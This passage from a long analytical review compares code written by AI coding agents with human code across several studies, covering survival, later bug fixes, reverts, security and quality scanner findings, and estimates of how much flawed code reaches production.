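Two other studies reached different results on who maintains agents' code, but they counted different things. Sawada and colleagues looked at all later commits to files that agents had created and found that people did about 83% of the maintenance. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked only at confirmed fixes within 30 days and found that the agent that wrote a pull request also made most of the follow-up fixes to it. Rahman and colleagues counted all follow-up pull requests to Devin's code within 30 days and found that agents made about a quarter of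 them.

The 87.7% probably overstates human effort, because it counts agent work as human when developers committed it from their own accounts. The figure does show that a person usually took responsibility for the change, and teams that adopt agents should plan for the time this takes.

### How to measure survival in your own code

Rahman and colleagues turned their results into a checklist for researchers. These steps adapt it for anyone who wants to measure how long code survives or check a published figure.

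1. Remove third-party code and files that software generates. Projects replace such files all at once, which makes the people who committed them look as if they write short-lived code.
2. Follow the line itself, not its line number, and use Git's options for detecting moved code and renamed files. Check a sample of the recorded changes by hand.
3. Keep every line. Taking at most 100 lines per file shrinks the largest pull requests, and this alone moved Devin's HR from 0.90 to 1.29.
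4. Report the result both by line and by pull request, and say what share of the lines comes from the largest few pull requests.
5. Report rewritten lines, deleted lines, deleted files and changes of spacing separately.
6. Compare agent code with human code from the same projects and, if possible, the same months. State how many projects contain both.
7. Calculate uncertainty by project. One way is to redraw the list of projects at random many times, with repeats allowed, and see how much the result varies. State the smallest difference that the data could have revealed.
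8. Give separate results for the first month and for later periods. If you require a longer follow-up, check which pull requests drop out.
9. To find out why code changed, have several language models classify the commits, and label a sample yourself. When three models agreed, they matched the human label 86% of the time, but when they split two to one, the majority was right only 54% of the time.
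10. Publish the results of all reasonable methods, not only the one you prefer.

A company with a single project can't do step 7 and should be careful about generalising, because projects can differ widely. In the project weave, 17% of the supervised agents' lines changed, compared with 93% of human lines. In mini-qr, 73% of the agents' lines changed, compared with 1% of human lines.

### What long survival can mean

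Code may last because it works well and nobody needs to change it, or because nobody has looked at it. A script that exports data once a year can stay unmodified for months whether or not it is correct.

How long code lasts depends heavily on which file it is in. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files containing agent code would change. A simple model using only a file's size and how often it had recently changed ranked a changed file above an unchanged one 78% of the time, compared with 70% for models based on the words in the code. Lines in test files also lasted longer than other lines, and 36% of supervised agents' lines were in test files, compared with 24% of people's. Adjusting for each file's history and type removed about a quarter of the agents' advantage.

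Code can also last because it is so hard to maintain that developers are afraid to change it. If a function is long, confusing and poorly tested, a developer may add a workaround beside it rather than risk breaking it, so the original lines all survive.

When developers across a company neglect maintenance, code can last longer regardless of its quality. According to LeadDev, GitClear found that changes to code more than a year old had fallen by 74% since 2023. Mackay (2026), in the company-sponsored article *AI is writing more code than ever, but is it good enough?*, takes GitClear's figures as a sign that developers are neglecting maintenance. If they are, old code will survive longer than it used to.

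Measuring survival in the files developers are still working on can help separate durable code from neglected code. Suppose an agent wrote 1,000 lines, 900 of them in files that nobody has opened since, and developers changed 60 of the other 100. Overall survival is 94%, but survival in the files people worked on is 40%. A team can find code that people avoid by looking for workarounds that have built up around it, or by asking developers which files they don't want to edit.

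Short survival is just as ambiguous, because most changes don't fix defects. After correcting for the language models' mistakes, Rahman and colleagues estimated that about 24% of the commits that modified agent code fixed a defect, about the same share as for human code. The rest added features, tidied the code or prevented future problems. Code with a security hole can also survive because nobody has found the hole.

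## Comparing defects, reverts and security flaws in merged code

How long code survives doesn't reliably show whether it is sound, so researchers also look at more direct signs of problems, such as later bug fixes, reverts, and warnings from tools that read code without running it. Two studies that compared agent and human code within the same projects found that agent code needed bug fixes roughly one and a half times as often as human code. The difference is small in absolute terms, and one of the two results depends on what the researchers count as a fix. The evidence on reverts and security flaws is more mixed.

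### Later bug fixes

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller followed the lines added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. When a later commit changed or deleted a line, they recorded the commit's purpose. They counted bug fixes, security fixes and reverts as corrective maintenance, but not new features, tidying or dependency updates. They compared agent and human lines within each project and adjusted for the kind of file, since documentation rarely needs a bug fix.

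Overall, agent lines changed about as often as human lines (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agent lines had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes (interval 2% to 108%). After 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

Projects with more agent code also had a larger share of corrective commits. When the agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. That would be a rise from 20% of commits to about 21%, for example. The model adjusts for each project's usual rate of corrective commits and its number of commits but not for its age, so part of this rise could come from projects needing more repairs as they mature.

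Xia and Miller then calculated a hazard ratio for each of 177 projects to see where agent lines changed sooner than human ones. The ratio was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. A project with a ratio of 1.10 and 20% unreviewed merges would be expected to have a ratio of about 1.30 if 50% of its merges were unreviewed. This "maintenance burden" counts all changes, not only corrections.

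The 6% estimate is uncertain, with an interval from almost zero to about 12%. The six project characteristics in the model explain only 6% of the variation between projects, and projects that skip review may also be younger or more experimental. Xia and Miller write that weak testing is also associated with a higher burden, but in their table the burden was higher in projects where test files made up a larger share of the changes. That estimate is too imprecise to support either view.

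### Deciding what counts as a fix

Xia and Miller sorted a very large number of commits by purpose to get the 46% figure. They used rules based on file types and commit messages, and used a language model for the unclear cases. One author labelled 100 commits by hand, and the labels almost always matched the classifier's.

Rahman and colleagues later applied the same design to their own data. They too found no clear difference in how often agent and human code changed overall, but whether agent code seemed to need more corrections depended on the classifier. Their keyword rules labelled 584 commits as corrective when three language models agreed on a different purpose, and made the opposite mistake only 57 times. The rules also labelled as corrective the commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines, because its message began with "fix:", while two of the three models classed it as tidying.

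Such mistakes can create a false difference between agents and people if agents use the word "fix" more freely. Keyword rules classified 46.9% of agents' changes as corrective, compared with 33.4% of people's, while language models classified a smaller share of agents' changes than people's as corrective. This matters for Xia and Miller's result because agents made almost half of the bug-fixing changes to agent-written lines in their data.

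That weakens the 46% figure but doesn't refute it. Xia and Miller's classifier matched human judgement far better than Rahman and colleagues' keyword rules did, and their data extend five months further. The two teams also measured different things. Rahman and colleagues found similar shares of corrective commits for agent and human code, but one fix can change one line or a hundred, so the rates per line could still differ.

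Rahman and colleagues labelled 618 commits by hand. In these, 28.1% of the changes to supervised agents' code were corrective, compared with 21.1% of the changes to human code. The language models' labels for the other 4,155 commits showed no difference, so the gap may be specific to the hand-labelled sample.

### Checking each fix against the original change

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked more carefully what each fix repaired. For every merged pull request, they looked for a later one that was merged into the same project within 30 days, was labelled as a fix, and changed at least one of the same files. They ignored files such as changelogs, which nearly every pull request touches. A language model then judged whether the later pull request corrected something the earlier one had introduced. A person rechecked 60 of the fixes the model had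 confirmed and agreed with the model on 54.

Of 4,505 agent pull requests, 22.9% had a later fix in one of the same files, but the second step confirmed such a fix for only 4.5%. A team that counts every later fix to the same file as a defect in the earlier change would overstate the number of defects about fivefold.

Over the same period, 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones had a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (interval 1.10 to 2.39). The code comes from AIDev, so it dates from mid-2025 or earlier.

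The search misses fixes that took longer than a month, affected only other files, or formed part of a larger change. These gaps may favour people, because a developer who notices a mistake in their own code may correct it while working on the next feature, which the search would miss, whereas agents often made a separate pull request for the repair. The comparison also does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the work.

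The studies by Xia and Miller and by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found similar ratios despite using different projects, units and definitions of a fix. Both intervals begin just above 1, so neither result is strong alone. Together they make it more likely than not that merged agent code in these projects needed somewhat more fixing than human code.

### Reverts

Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* covers 37,623 pull requests from AIDev, 4,027 of them written by people. It follows the merged ones for 90 days.

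| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ clearly from people, and in opposite directions. An average for all agents is therefore misleading. The average calculated from the table is 7.7%, well below the human rate, but excluding Codex raises it to 13.0%, above the human rate.

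Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if the file it had changed most later received a commit whose message looked like a revert message. This method misses code that a developer deletes by hand or rewrites under an ordinary commit message, as well as any revert that doesn't touch the most-changed file.

The method can also overcount, because it matches the file and the wording of the message, not the change that the developer undid. If ten pull requests modify the same file and a developer then reverts the last one, all ten could count as reverted. That may be why the human rate here is 11.5%, while Microsoft's search of pull request titles in dotnet/runtime gave less than 1% for both Copilot's agent and everyone else. Part of the difference between Codex and Devin could then come from how often the files they worked on were changed.

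The projects differ too. The human pull requests come from 810 projects that also received agent pull requests, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests come from those projects. Codex's 6.1% covers nearly all its merged work, regardless of project. An agent will look good if it does much of its work in a project that rarely reverts anything.

The ranking by confirmed fixes differs from the ranking by reverts. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, 5.5% of Codex's pull requests needed a confirmed fix, compared with 3.7% of Devin's. Codex may produce more small faults that developers repair and fewer changes that they revert, or one of the two measures may be misleading. Either way, a low revert rate does not show that an agent's code has few defects.

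### Security findings

Three studies compared how often scanning tools flag possible security flaws in new agent and human code.

| Study | What it counts | Agent code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | New findings per changed line of source code | 1.14 times the human rate | 1 |
| Kraishan | Pull requests with at least one suspicious pattern | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Baumann and colleagues | New findings per 1,000 added lines | 0.47 (vibe coding), 0.15 (collaborative) | 0.12 |

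Xia and Miller scanned the changed files before and after each commit with Semgrep, a tool that searches code for patterns known to cause security problems, and counted the new findings. Agents introduced serious findings at 1.51 times the human rate, a larger difference than for findings overall. A second tool checked whether the outside software that a project relies on has known vulnerabilities. Agents introduced 10% more of these vulnerabilities than humans did per line of dependency lists, and 15% more serious ones.

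Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns linked to eight kinds of weakness, such as passwords written directly into the code. Agents did better than people mainly because fewer of their pull requests contained hardcoded credentials (0.9%, compared with 2.2%). These searches are crude, however. An early version of one pattern, meant to find unsafe file paths, also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it.

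#### Vibe coding

Baumann and colleagues also ran Semgrep before and after each commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced about one finding per 2,100 added lines, compared with one per 8,300 in human-only commits. Vibe-coded commits also fixed slightly more existing findings (0.08 per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.04), but the extra fixes offset little of the difference.

A third of the new findings across all modes came from one rule about GitHub Actions, the service that runs many projects' automated checks. Projects often refer to other people's components for the service by a version tag, which the component's owner, or someone who has broken into the owner's account, can later point at different code. The risk is real, but the fault is in a configuration file rather than the program itself. New projects need such files early, so vibe coding could have more of these findings partly because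 people use it to start projects. Another 13% came from a rule about building file paths in JavaScript without checking the input.

The human-only rate may also be too low. If all the rates cover the same commits, an overall rate of 0.13 and a human-only rate of 0.12 mean that vibe-coded commits account for at most about 6% of the added lines, even though 41% of sessions were vibe coding. The human-only commits must then include some very large ones, perhaps with data or generated files, which add many lines but few findings. The nearly fourfold difference is a good reason to scan vibe-coded work, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much less secure that work is.

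### Code-quality warnings

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of warnings in AI code, analysed about 302,600 commits signed by five AI tools in 6,299 projects. It ran three scanning tools on the code before and after each commit and found 484,366 new issues. The study did not compare these commits with human-written ones.

Of these issues, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables or error handling that hides every error, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it fail. Another 6.0% were probable bugs, and 4.7% concerned security. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 86% of the issues in it were real.

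Commits introduced 1.6 issues on average, but about 91% introduced none and the rest averaged 17.5. The probable mistakes were even more concentrated, with all 28,931 in 1,650 commits. Most were references to something the code never defined. In one case, Devin's code passed a value called "cache" that did not exist, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

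AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%), so most issues that disappear may do so quickly, while the rest stay. This is only a guess, because the age groups come from different projects and models. An issue also counts as resolved if someone deletes or rewrites the whole file, so the 77% that disappeared were not all repairs.

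*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used the scanner SonarQube to check 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new issue. Only 48 of the 1,190 issues were classed as bugs, but SonarQube gave 41 of those its highest severity rating. The most common bug was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments.

Cursor's fixes introduced an average of 8.3 issues each, compared with 0.5 for Codex's, but a single pull request produced 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. When Cynthia and colleagues measured issues per changed line, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant. The study included only 40 fixes by Cursor and 15 by Claude Code, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

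A study by He and colleagues used the difference-in-differences method to look at 807 whole projects that adopted Cursor, instead of individual changes. According to Xia and Miller's summary, development sped up for a while, but complexity and scanner warnings rose and stayed higher, which eventually slowed the projects down. Liu and colleagues point out that studies like this infer AI use from signs such as a configuration file, so they can't show which code the AI wrote. However, such studies do include AI code that isn't marked as AI-written, and any effect on the code that people write around it.

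### Why the studies disagree

People choose which tasks to give an agent, and that choice alone can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, agents do worse than people on both kinds of task.

| Task | Agents' changes | Flawed | People's changes | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 16 (2%) | 200 | 2 (1%) |
| Hard | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 64 (8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) | 1,000 | 66 (6.6%) |

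Agents look much better overall because people gave them mostly easy work. None of the studies assigned tasks at random. Xia and Miller's adjustment for file type helps a little, but a one-line correction and a new payment system can both be changes to source files.

Comparing the share of pull requests with a flaw puts large ones at a disadvantage, just as counting whole commits does when measuring survival. In Kraishan's data, 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests had a suspicious security pattern, about twice the human share, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people.

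Counting flaws per line solves this problem but favours whoever writes more code for the same task. If an agent writes 200 lines for a task and introduces two flaws, while a person writes 100 lines and introduces 1.5 on average, the agent has fewer flaws per line but more per finished task.

Results also vary greatly between projects. In Xia and Miller's data, real differences between projects, rather than chance, explained almost all the variation in how agent lines fared relative to human ones. The studies also selected their samples differently, so there is no reason to expect one ratio to hold for all of them. Xia and Miller's projects all had at least three months of agent activity, Kraishan's had more than 100 stars, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' had at least 500. The developers in *SWE-chat* had agreed to publish their sessions.

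A figure for "AI code" also depends on which agents wrote most of it and when. Codex dominates AIDev, which ends in July 2025. Liu and colleagues' data run to March 2026 and Xia and Miller's to May. Only *SWE-chat* includes code from the second half of 2026. The older results still show how to measure defects, but they are weak evidence about the code agents write today.

A scanner finds only what its rules describe. It can flag an unused variable in any project, but it can't detect that a shop charges for delivery on an order that should ship free. Scans will therefore overrate agents' code if agents write tidy code that doesn't meet the requirements, and underrate it if they write sound code that breaks many style rules.

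### Designing a fair comparison

The best comparison would randomly assign each task to an agent or a person, using only tasks the team is willing to give to either. This can go wrong if developers hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI, as they did in METR's second experiment. The team should therefore list the tasks before assigning them and record any that someone later withdraws. It also has to decide which tools the human group may use. If those developers keep their autocomplete, the experiment compares agents with people who have some AI help, which may well be the more useful comparison.

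Both groups' code should go through the same tests and review. The team should also record rejected and abandoned attempts, because a tool that produces bad code can still show few defects after merging if reviewers catch the faults first. Comparing merged changes is enough to judge what reaches production, but judging the tool requires comparing all attempts.

After several months, someone who doesn't know who wrote the original code should read each later fix and decide whether it corrects a fault in that code. This avoids relying on words such as "fix" in commit messages. The same person can check for reverts by tracing which change a developer undid. Scanner findings are worth adding if the team reports serious ones separately and says how many come from the most common rule. The team should report each result per task and per line.

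Such an experiment needs more tasks than most teams expect. A team would need about 2,500 pull requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 2.34% versus 3.68% needing a fix. A more common outcome requires far fewer. About 290 per group are enough if careful reviewers inspect every change without knowing who wrote it and find a flaw in 20% of one group and 30% of the other. Changes to the same part of a program tend to share faults, so the numbers needed should be somewhat higher.

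A team that can't assign tasks at random can compare existing changes from the same project, the same months and the same type of task, and leave out changes whose author is uncertain. It should also check whether the result holds for small changes and for large ones. People will still have given agents the work they expected agents to do well, so the comparison will probably make agents look better than they are.

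## Estimating how much lower-quality code reaches production

Nobody has counted the flawed lines of AI-written code in running software, so any figure is an estimate. Acceptance rates are a poor starting point, because code of very different quality can have the same rate.

### What an acceptance rate leaves open

Suppose an agent produces 100 changes, 40 of them flawed, and developers accept 60. If they choose perfectly, they accept the 60 sound changes and none of the flawed ones. If they choose as badly as possible, they accept all 40 flawed changes and 20 sound ones, so 67% of what they accept is flawed. In general, if developers accept a share A of the code and a share b of the generated code is flawed,

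lowest flawed share of accepted code = max(0, (A + b − 1) ÷ A)

highest flawed share of accepted code = min(1, b ÷ A)

Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. If 40 of 100 changes are flawed, a reviewer who passes 80% of the sound changes and 30% of the flawed ones accepts 48 sound changes and 12 flawed ones, so 20% of the accepted changes are flawed. A reviewer who passes 60% of each kind also accepts 60 changes, but 40% of them are flawed.

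The range narrows as the acceptance rate rises. If developers accept 90 of the 100 changes, they reject only 10, so they accept at least 30 of the 40 flawed ones. Between 33% and 44% of the accepted changes are therefore flawed. When the acceptance rate is very high, the accepted code is about as good as the generated code, but the rate doesn't measure how good either is.

An increase in the acceptance rate is ambiguous too. Suppose the first reviewer's rate rises from 60% to 70%. If the reviewer is as careful as before, the agent must have improved, and now only 20% of its changes and 9% of the accepted ones are flawed. But if the agent is the same and the reviewer now passes 55% of its flawed changes, 31% of the accepted ones are flawed.

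An acceptance rate becomes much more useful once a company has audited its reviewers with changes of known quality. If they pass a share S of sound changes and a share F of flawed ones, then

flawed share of generated code = (S − A) ÷ (S − F)

For the first reviewer, this gives (80 − 60) ÷ (80 − 30) = 40%, as it should. But small errors in the audit can change the result noticeably. If the reviewer actually passes 75% of sound changes instead of 80%, the answer is 33%. The formula also becomes inaccurate when reviewers change their habits, so the company would have to repeat the audit from time to time.

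### A volume estimate

To follow flaws all the way to users, an estimate also has to allow for later checks:

AI flaws reaching users = lines merged × AI share × flaws per AI line × share that later checks miss

Later checks include trial releases to a few users and tests that run after the merge. The total is this result plus the result of the same calculation for human-written lines.

Imagine a company whose developers merge a million lines a year without AI. This illustration counts security-scanner findings, because *SWE-chat* has rates for both kinds of code: 0.12 new findings per 1,000 lines in human-only commits and 0.47 in vibe-coded ones. At first, the company has 1,000 × 0.12 = 120 findings a year. It then adopts agents and merges 30% more lines, in line with the growth that Chen and Stratton found, and half of all its lines now come from vibe coding. If later checks catch nothing,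 the total is

650 × 0.47 + 650 × 0.12 = 384

If the vibe-coded lines had the same rate of findings as the other lines, the company would have 156 findings. So 36 of the 264 additional findings come from having more code, and 228 come from the higher rate in vibe-coded lines.

The next table halves one input at a time.

| Input halved | Change | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 384 |
| Lines merged | 1.3 million to 650,000 | 192 |
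| Share that later checks miss | 100% to 50% | 192 |
| Findings per 1,000 AI lines | 0.47 to 0.235 | 231 |
| AI share of lines | 50% to 25% | 270 |
| Findings per 1,000 human lines | 0.12 to 0.06 | 345 |

The first two changes have the largest effect because they apply to every line, whoever wrote it. But these changes add little uncertainty, because a company can count its merged lines. The flaw rate of AI code is much harder to estimate. In Xia and Miller's scans, AI lines had only 1.14 times as many findings as human ones. With that ratio, the total is 167, and lower quality accounts for 11 of the findings instead of 228. The AI share, which companies like to publish, affects the total only if AI and human code differ in quality. At equal quality, the total is 156 whether AI writes 10% of the code or 90%.

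The share of flaws that later checks miss could matter just as much, but the studies of merged AI code don't measure it, and it may rise as models improve. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compares agents with chatbots on statistical scripts. Agents removed almost all the loud failures, where the script doesn't run or leaves out results, but only about half of the silent ones, where it returns a wrong value. If a chatbot's scripts had 50 failures of each kind, an agent's would have about 25 in total, nearly all of them silent. A check that catches only loud failures would catch half of the chatbot's failures and hardly any of the agent's. Production software has more safeguards than a short script, but its remaining flaws could also be fewer and harder to catch.

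These totals count scanner findings, not defects. To estimate the number of bugs, a company needs a bug rate from its own code and a count of only the lines that users run, excluding tests.

### How much of the extra code gets released

The estimate assumes that merged code is released. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, suggests that it often is not. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. They chose controls from the previous year because many developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

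The table shows the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds up the three generations of tools.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents beside the developer | Agents working alone | All three, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
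| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | n/a | 1.3 times |

Some of the increase could come from developers adopting tools just as they start a busy period. To test this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. Paying for a GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and adopting Docker, a software-packaging tool, raised them by 23%. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gains from agents.

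The 17.3 figure is unsuitable for the volume formula because it averages individual percentage changes, which gives great weight to people who wrote little before. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. The figure also adds together effects from different people, since the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. Chen and Stratton's figure for whole firms is a better guide to how much a company's code will grow.

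#### Why extra code may not reach users

Demirer and colleagues explain the falling numbers with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. More code is of little use if nobody has time to organise, review and release it. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results, which gives

gain at a stage = (0.75 × (gain at the previous stage)⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

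The exponents come from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This measures how well additional code can make up for a shortage of human effort, and a value far below 1 means it does so poorly. Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines. For that increase, the formula gives 1.55 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. After four more stages, it gives 1.09 times as many releases, compared with 1.10 in the data. Even with unlimited lines, the formula gives only 1.59 times as many files.

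The researchers acknowledge that the model is highly simplified. It underpredicts what agents achieve in the middle stages, which they attribute to agents also doing some of the later work, such as opening pull requests. If future agents take over more of these stages, a larger share of the extra code will reach users.

Data from companies show a similar bottleneck. CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code, measures activity by how often these checks run. According to its *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), the median team's activity rose 15% on feature branches, where developers work on unfinished changes, but fell 7% on the main branch. In *More code, less delivery*, Bowley argues that only the main-branch figure measures delivery, because work on a feature branch isn't finished until somebody merges it into the main branch.

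More of the work has reached main since then. In October, *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, an article in CircleCI's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reported that the number of workflows active on a typical day had grown 17% on main and 40% on feature branches since the first quarter. The median main-branch workflow still ran about 1.7 times a day. These figures count how often checks run, so they would miss growth in the size of each change.

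Unfinished work may still be released later. The newsletter illustrates this with Little's law, by which the average time a change takes equals the number of changes in progress divided by the number finished per week. A team with 20 changes in progress that finishes 10 a week takes an average of two weeks per change. If agents raise the number in progress to 40 without raising the number finished, the average becomes four weeks. Any flaws in the waiting changes then reach production an average of two weeks later, unless someone finds them first.

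Released software may also have few users, which limits the harm its flaws can do. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Some of these apps may be poor, or people may not have found them.

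#### Whether the flawed part stays behind

The drop from 17.3 to 1.3 is not a rejection rate, so it does not show that projects hold back the bad code and release the good. The researchers collected activity from projects' main branches, so most of the extra lines had probably been merged already. They also counted releases without measuring their size. A project that used to make 10 releases a year of 1,000 lines each could ship 17.3 times as much code in 13 releases of about 13,300 lines each.

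The first and last rows also describe different developers. The researchers could measure growth in releases only for people who had made releases before adopting the tool. Among Claude Code users, that was 2,800 of about 17,000.

Even when developers leave some merged code unreleased, it may not be the flawed code. The study doesn't measure code quality directly. Suppose developers merge 100 changes, 20 of them flawed, and release only 30. By the same bounds as for acceptance, between 0% and 67% of the released changes could be flawed. If the choice has nothing to do with quality, the expected share stays at 20%. Developers tend to release what customers want or what they need to meet a deadline, so they may ship a badly written feature and never release a tidy internal script.

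### Delivery stability and incidents

If much more flawed code were reaching users, more releases should fail. The longest-running evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys people who build software. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) reports nearly 5,000 responses. DORA looks at throughput, or how fast changes are delivered, and stability, which falls when releases fail and people have to repair or undo them.

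Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), a vendor's paper, gives DORA's 2024 estimates as 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% less stability for every 25% increase in AI adoption. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but RedMonk (2025) notes that it was still associated with instability. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, was not surprised, telling TechTarget that teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

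DORA's figures come from respondents' answers about the main application or service they work on, not from counts of incidents (*Survey Questions*, 2025). People who use AI heavily may also work in teams that would have had unstable releases anyway. DORA compares people with similar traits, environments and processes, which removes some of these differences but not all.

The most specific figure for 2026 comes from DORA's report on the return on investment in AI. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), a post on a personal blog, the change failure rate in DORA's model rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. This rate is the share of releases that cause a failure needing an immediate fix. Releasing more often would increase the number of failures further. A company that went from 100 releases a month at 5% to 130 at 6% would have 7.8 failures a month instead of 5, or 56%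 more.

Such a rise can happen without worse code, because larger releases fail more often even when every line has the same small chance of causing a failure. The failure rate would rise from 5% to 6% if releases grew by about 21% and the quality of each line stayed the same.

The 56% increase in failures also allows a rough check on the volume estimate. In the illustration, findings rose to 3.2 times their original number at *SWE-chat*'s rate for vibe coding, and to 1.4 times with Xia and Miller's ratio. Failures rose to 1.56 times their original number, which is much closer to the second figure. This is weak evidence, because scanner findings and failed releases are different things, and both the 6% and the 30% growth in releases are assumptions. But it does not support the idea that AI has multiplied the problems users see.

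#### The 242% figure

7ynk3r also cites DORA for a 242% increase in incidents per pull request and a nearly 60% increase in monthly incidents. Other accounts credit the 242% figure to a different report, so it may not be DORA's own measurement.

The two increases are also hard to reconcile. If incidents per pull request rose to 3.42 times their old level and total incidents rose to 1.6 times theirs, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but nearly every other dataset shows it increasing. The two figures may average over different teams or count incidents differently. Until somebody publishes the method, the 60% rise in total incidents is more plausible, because it would fit with modest growth in both the number of releases and their failure rate.

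#### Failed builds

In CircleCI's data, 70.8% of main-branch workflows succeeded in the first quarter of 2026, far below the mid-80s of 2023 and 2024. CircleCI (2026) reports that the share rose to 76.7% in the second quarter. A failed workflow usually means that an automated check stopped the code before release, so developers lose time but users never see the problem. The success rate is therefore not a direct measure of failures in production, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of them.

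A low success rate could mean that developers are merging more broken code or that companies are testing more thoroughly. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how many incidents the same companies had, which CircleCI's success rates don't show.

### The case that more flawed code is getting through

The amount of merged code has grown. Spotify more than doubled the number of changes it merges each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports a 98% increase in merged pull requests among the vendor's customers. Demirer and colleagues found that monthly merges in public GitHub projects have been rising well above their earlier trend since early 2025. If a company merges twice as many changes, it has to halve the share that are flawed to keep the number of flawed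 changes constant.

There is little evidence that AI code is clean enough for that. In the two comparisons within projects, merged agent code needed fixes about one and a half times as often as human code. Those results come mostly from older agents. The argument would be weaker if newer agents wrote code with fewer faults than people do, but no comparison has yet shown that they do.

The number of people checking the code has not grown as much as the amount of code. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains in which teams reported pressure on reviews and concerns about reliability. Scientific American cites data on more than 500 developers from Multitudes, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The developers merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside their usual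 hours. Tired reviewers may miss more problems, but the data don't show whether that happened here.

### The case that companies are containing it

Companies can also improve their checks. When Spotify's merges doubled, it reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, monitoring of running software and ability to roll back bad releases. Rolling back quickly limits how many users a flaw affects, though it doesn't prevent the flaw from reaching users. CircleCI's customers now run more checks per workflow than earlier in the year, yet more of their workflows succeed and they repair broken main branches sooner. This would fit with developers learning to use agents better, although CircleCI sells the checks and benefits from that conclusion.

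Reviewers seem to have caught part of the increase too, since those in Chen and Stratton's data sent back many more pull requests and bug reports didn't rise significantly. AI can also do some of the checking. Meta's test generator stopped four changes that would have caused serious failures. DORA's results for throughput improved within a year, and its results for stability could improve too.

How much better would the checks have to become? Take the 30% growth in lines, suppose that agents write half of the code, and apply the 46% higher rate of corrective changes that Xia and Miller found. The number of flaws merged would then rise to

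1.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.46) = 1.6 times

its earlier level. If later checks used to miss half of all flaws, they would now have to miss no more than 31% to keep the number reaching users where it was. A company that invests in testing could plausibly achieve that. One that adopts agents and leaves everything else alone probably won't.

This fits DORA's own view that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026) summarises the May report similarly, saying that organisations without clear workflows and strong reviews get more of the problems they already have. An industry average may therefore hide differences between companies, with fewer flaws reaching users at some and many more at others.

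The number of flaws entering main branches has probably grown, because there is much more code and no good evidence that it has become cleaner. It is less certain that users encounter more flaws, because DORA's surveys suggest they do but the bug reports in Chen and Stratton's data show no clear increase. Only the highest estimates of AI's flaw rate, or incident figures of uncertain origin, would support a severalfold increase.

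### Making the estimate for one company

A company has two things that outside researchers lack: a record of its releases and a record of what went wrong with them.

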